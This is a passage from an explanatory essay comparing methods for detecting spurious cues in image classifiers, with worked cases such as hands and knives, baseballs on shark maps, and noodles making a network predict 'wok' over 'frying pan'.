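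One feature responded to hands. It was often active when the detector predicted a knife, a mobile phone or another handheld object, including some cases where the object was unclear or missing. The researchers suggest that the detector may use the hand as a shortcut.

This suspicion is plausible, but they only observed that the hand feature and the knife predictions occurred together. That would also happen if the detector had mistaken a shiny ring for a blade. To show that the hand feature raises the score for "knife", they would have to set the feature to zero and see whether the score falls. Their software can change activations while a model runs, so this test should be easy to add.

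### How the searches compare with class maps

The methods make different compromises between the number of classes they cover and the strength of their evidence:

| Method | Must the data contain the cue? | Who names it? | Test of reliance | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of two classes | Yes, or something that excites the same detector | A reader, from icons and labels | Pasting the cue into photographs | Three pairs tested |
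| Grouped heatmaps | Yes | A reader, from examples in each group | Removing and pasting the tag | A dataset of 20 |
| Crowd-labelled neurons | Yes | Workers judge only whether it is part of the object | Adding noise to the region | All 1,000 labelled |
| Photographs of the cue alone | Yes | Two labellers | Omitting the object; removing components from the logit | All 1,000 screened, 100 tested |
| Concept circuits | Yes, for the dictionary to learn it | A reader, after the program flags it | None for the two flagged cues | Two shown |

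Unlike methods that synthesize patches, all of these need data containing the cue or something else that activates the same detector. *SpurLens* avoids the naming step by having a language model suggest the cues, but it can miss a cue that nobody would think of.

The baseball on the map of great white sharks is such a cue, and the crowd study would probably have missed it too. The workers saw only photographs that the network had assigned to the class. For the shared detector, these would show sharks' mouths, and the workers would reasonably decide that the neuron responds to part of the animal. The atlas revealed the problem because it also showed how much the same activations contributed to "baseball".

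A concept circuit might reveal or hide the link between baseballs and sharks, depending on how the transcoder divides the activations. If baseballs have their own feature, with a strong edge to the shark feature, it would rarely be active in photographs of sharks, so the rule could flag it as spurious. If a single feature covers both stitching and teeth, it would often be active in those photographs, and the rule would count it as causal.

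### Looking for noodles in photographs of woks

How much a network appears to rely on a cue depends on the test. For example, noodles make the network favour "wok" over "frying pan". Pasting noodles into photographs of frying pans measured the effect of adding them, but not how much the network needs them to recognise a wok.

The crowd study comes closer to measuring that need. Workers labelled at least two of the five neurons for "wok" as spurious. When Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that excited one of them, a standard ResNet-50 recognised 30 fewer of the 65 woks. It recognised 25 fewer when they did the same for a second. The first neuron is also among the most important for "soup bowl", and workers called it spurious there too. Woks and soup bowls both hold food, so the neuron may respond to food in general. But the label "spurious" doesn't show whether the food is noodles,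 and the noise could also have obscured part of the pan.

Grouping heatmaps would be less useful here than it was for the photographer's tag, which did not overlap with the horse. Noodles lie inside the wok, often near the middle of the picture, so a heatmap that highlights them could look much like one that highlights the pan.

Testing the network only on photographs of noodles without a pan could miss the problem. Suppose that a frying pan adds 7 to the "frying pan" logit and 6 to the "wok" logit, that noodles add 2 to "wok" and nothing to "frying pan", and that nothing else in the image affects these two logits. The network classifies an empty frying pan correctly, with logits of 7 and 6, but adding noodles raises the "wok" logit to 8 and changes the classification to "wok". A plate of noodles without a pan scores only 2 for "wok" and would probably get a much higher logit for "carbonara".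 The network would therefore not classify it as "wok", and the noodles wouldn't count as harmful under Neuhaus and colleagues' definition. Their test is designed for cues that are sufficient to produce a classification without the object, whereas noodles can cause an error just by changing which of two similar pans the network predicts.

In a concept circuit, a strong edge from a noodle feature to a wok feature would be easy to find, but the method would flag it or not depending on how often noodles appear with woks in the three datasets. The rule might classify noodles as spurious if they appeared in 5% of the photographs and would classify them as causal if they appeared in half, although the network would be relying on the same food in both cases. Comparing the noodle feature's edges to "wok" and to "frying pan" would be more informative, because the fault comes from the difference between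 them.
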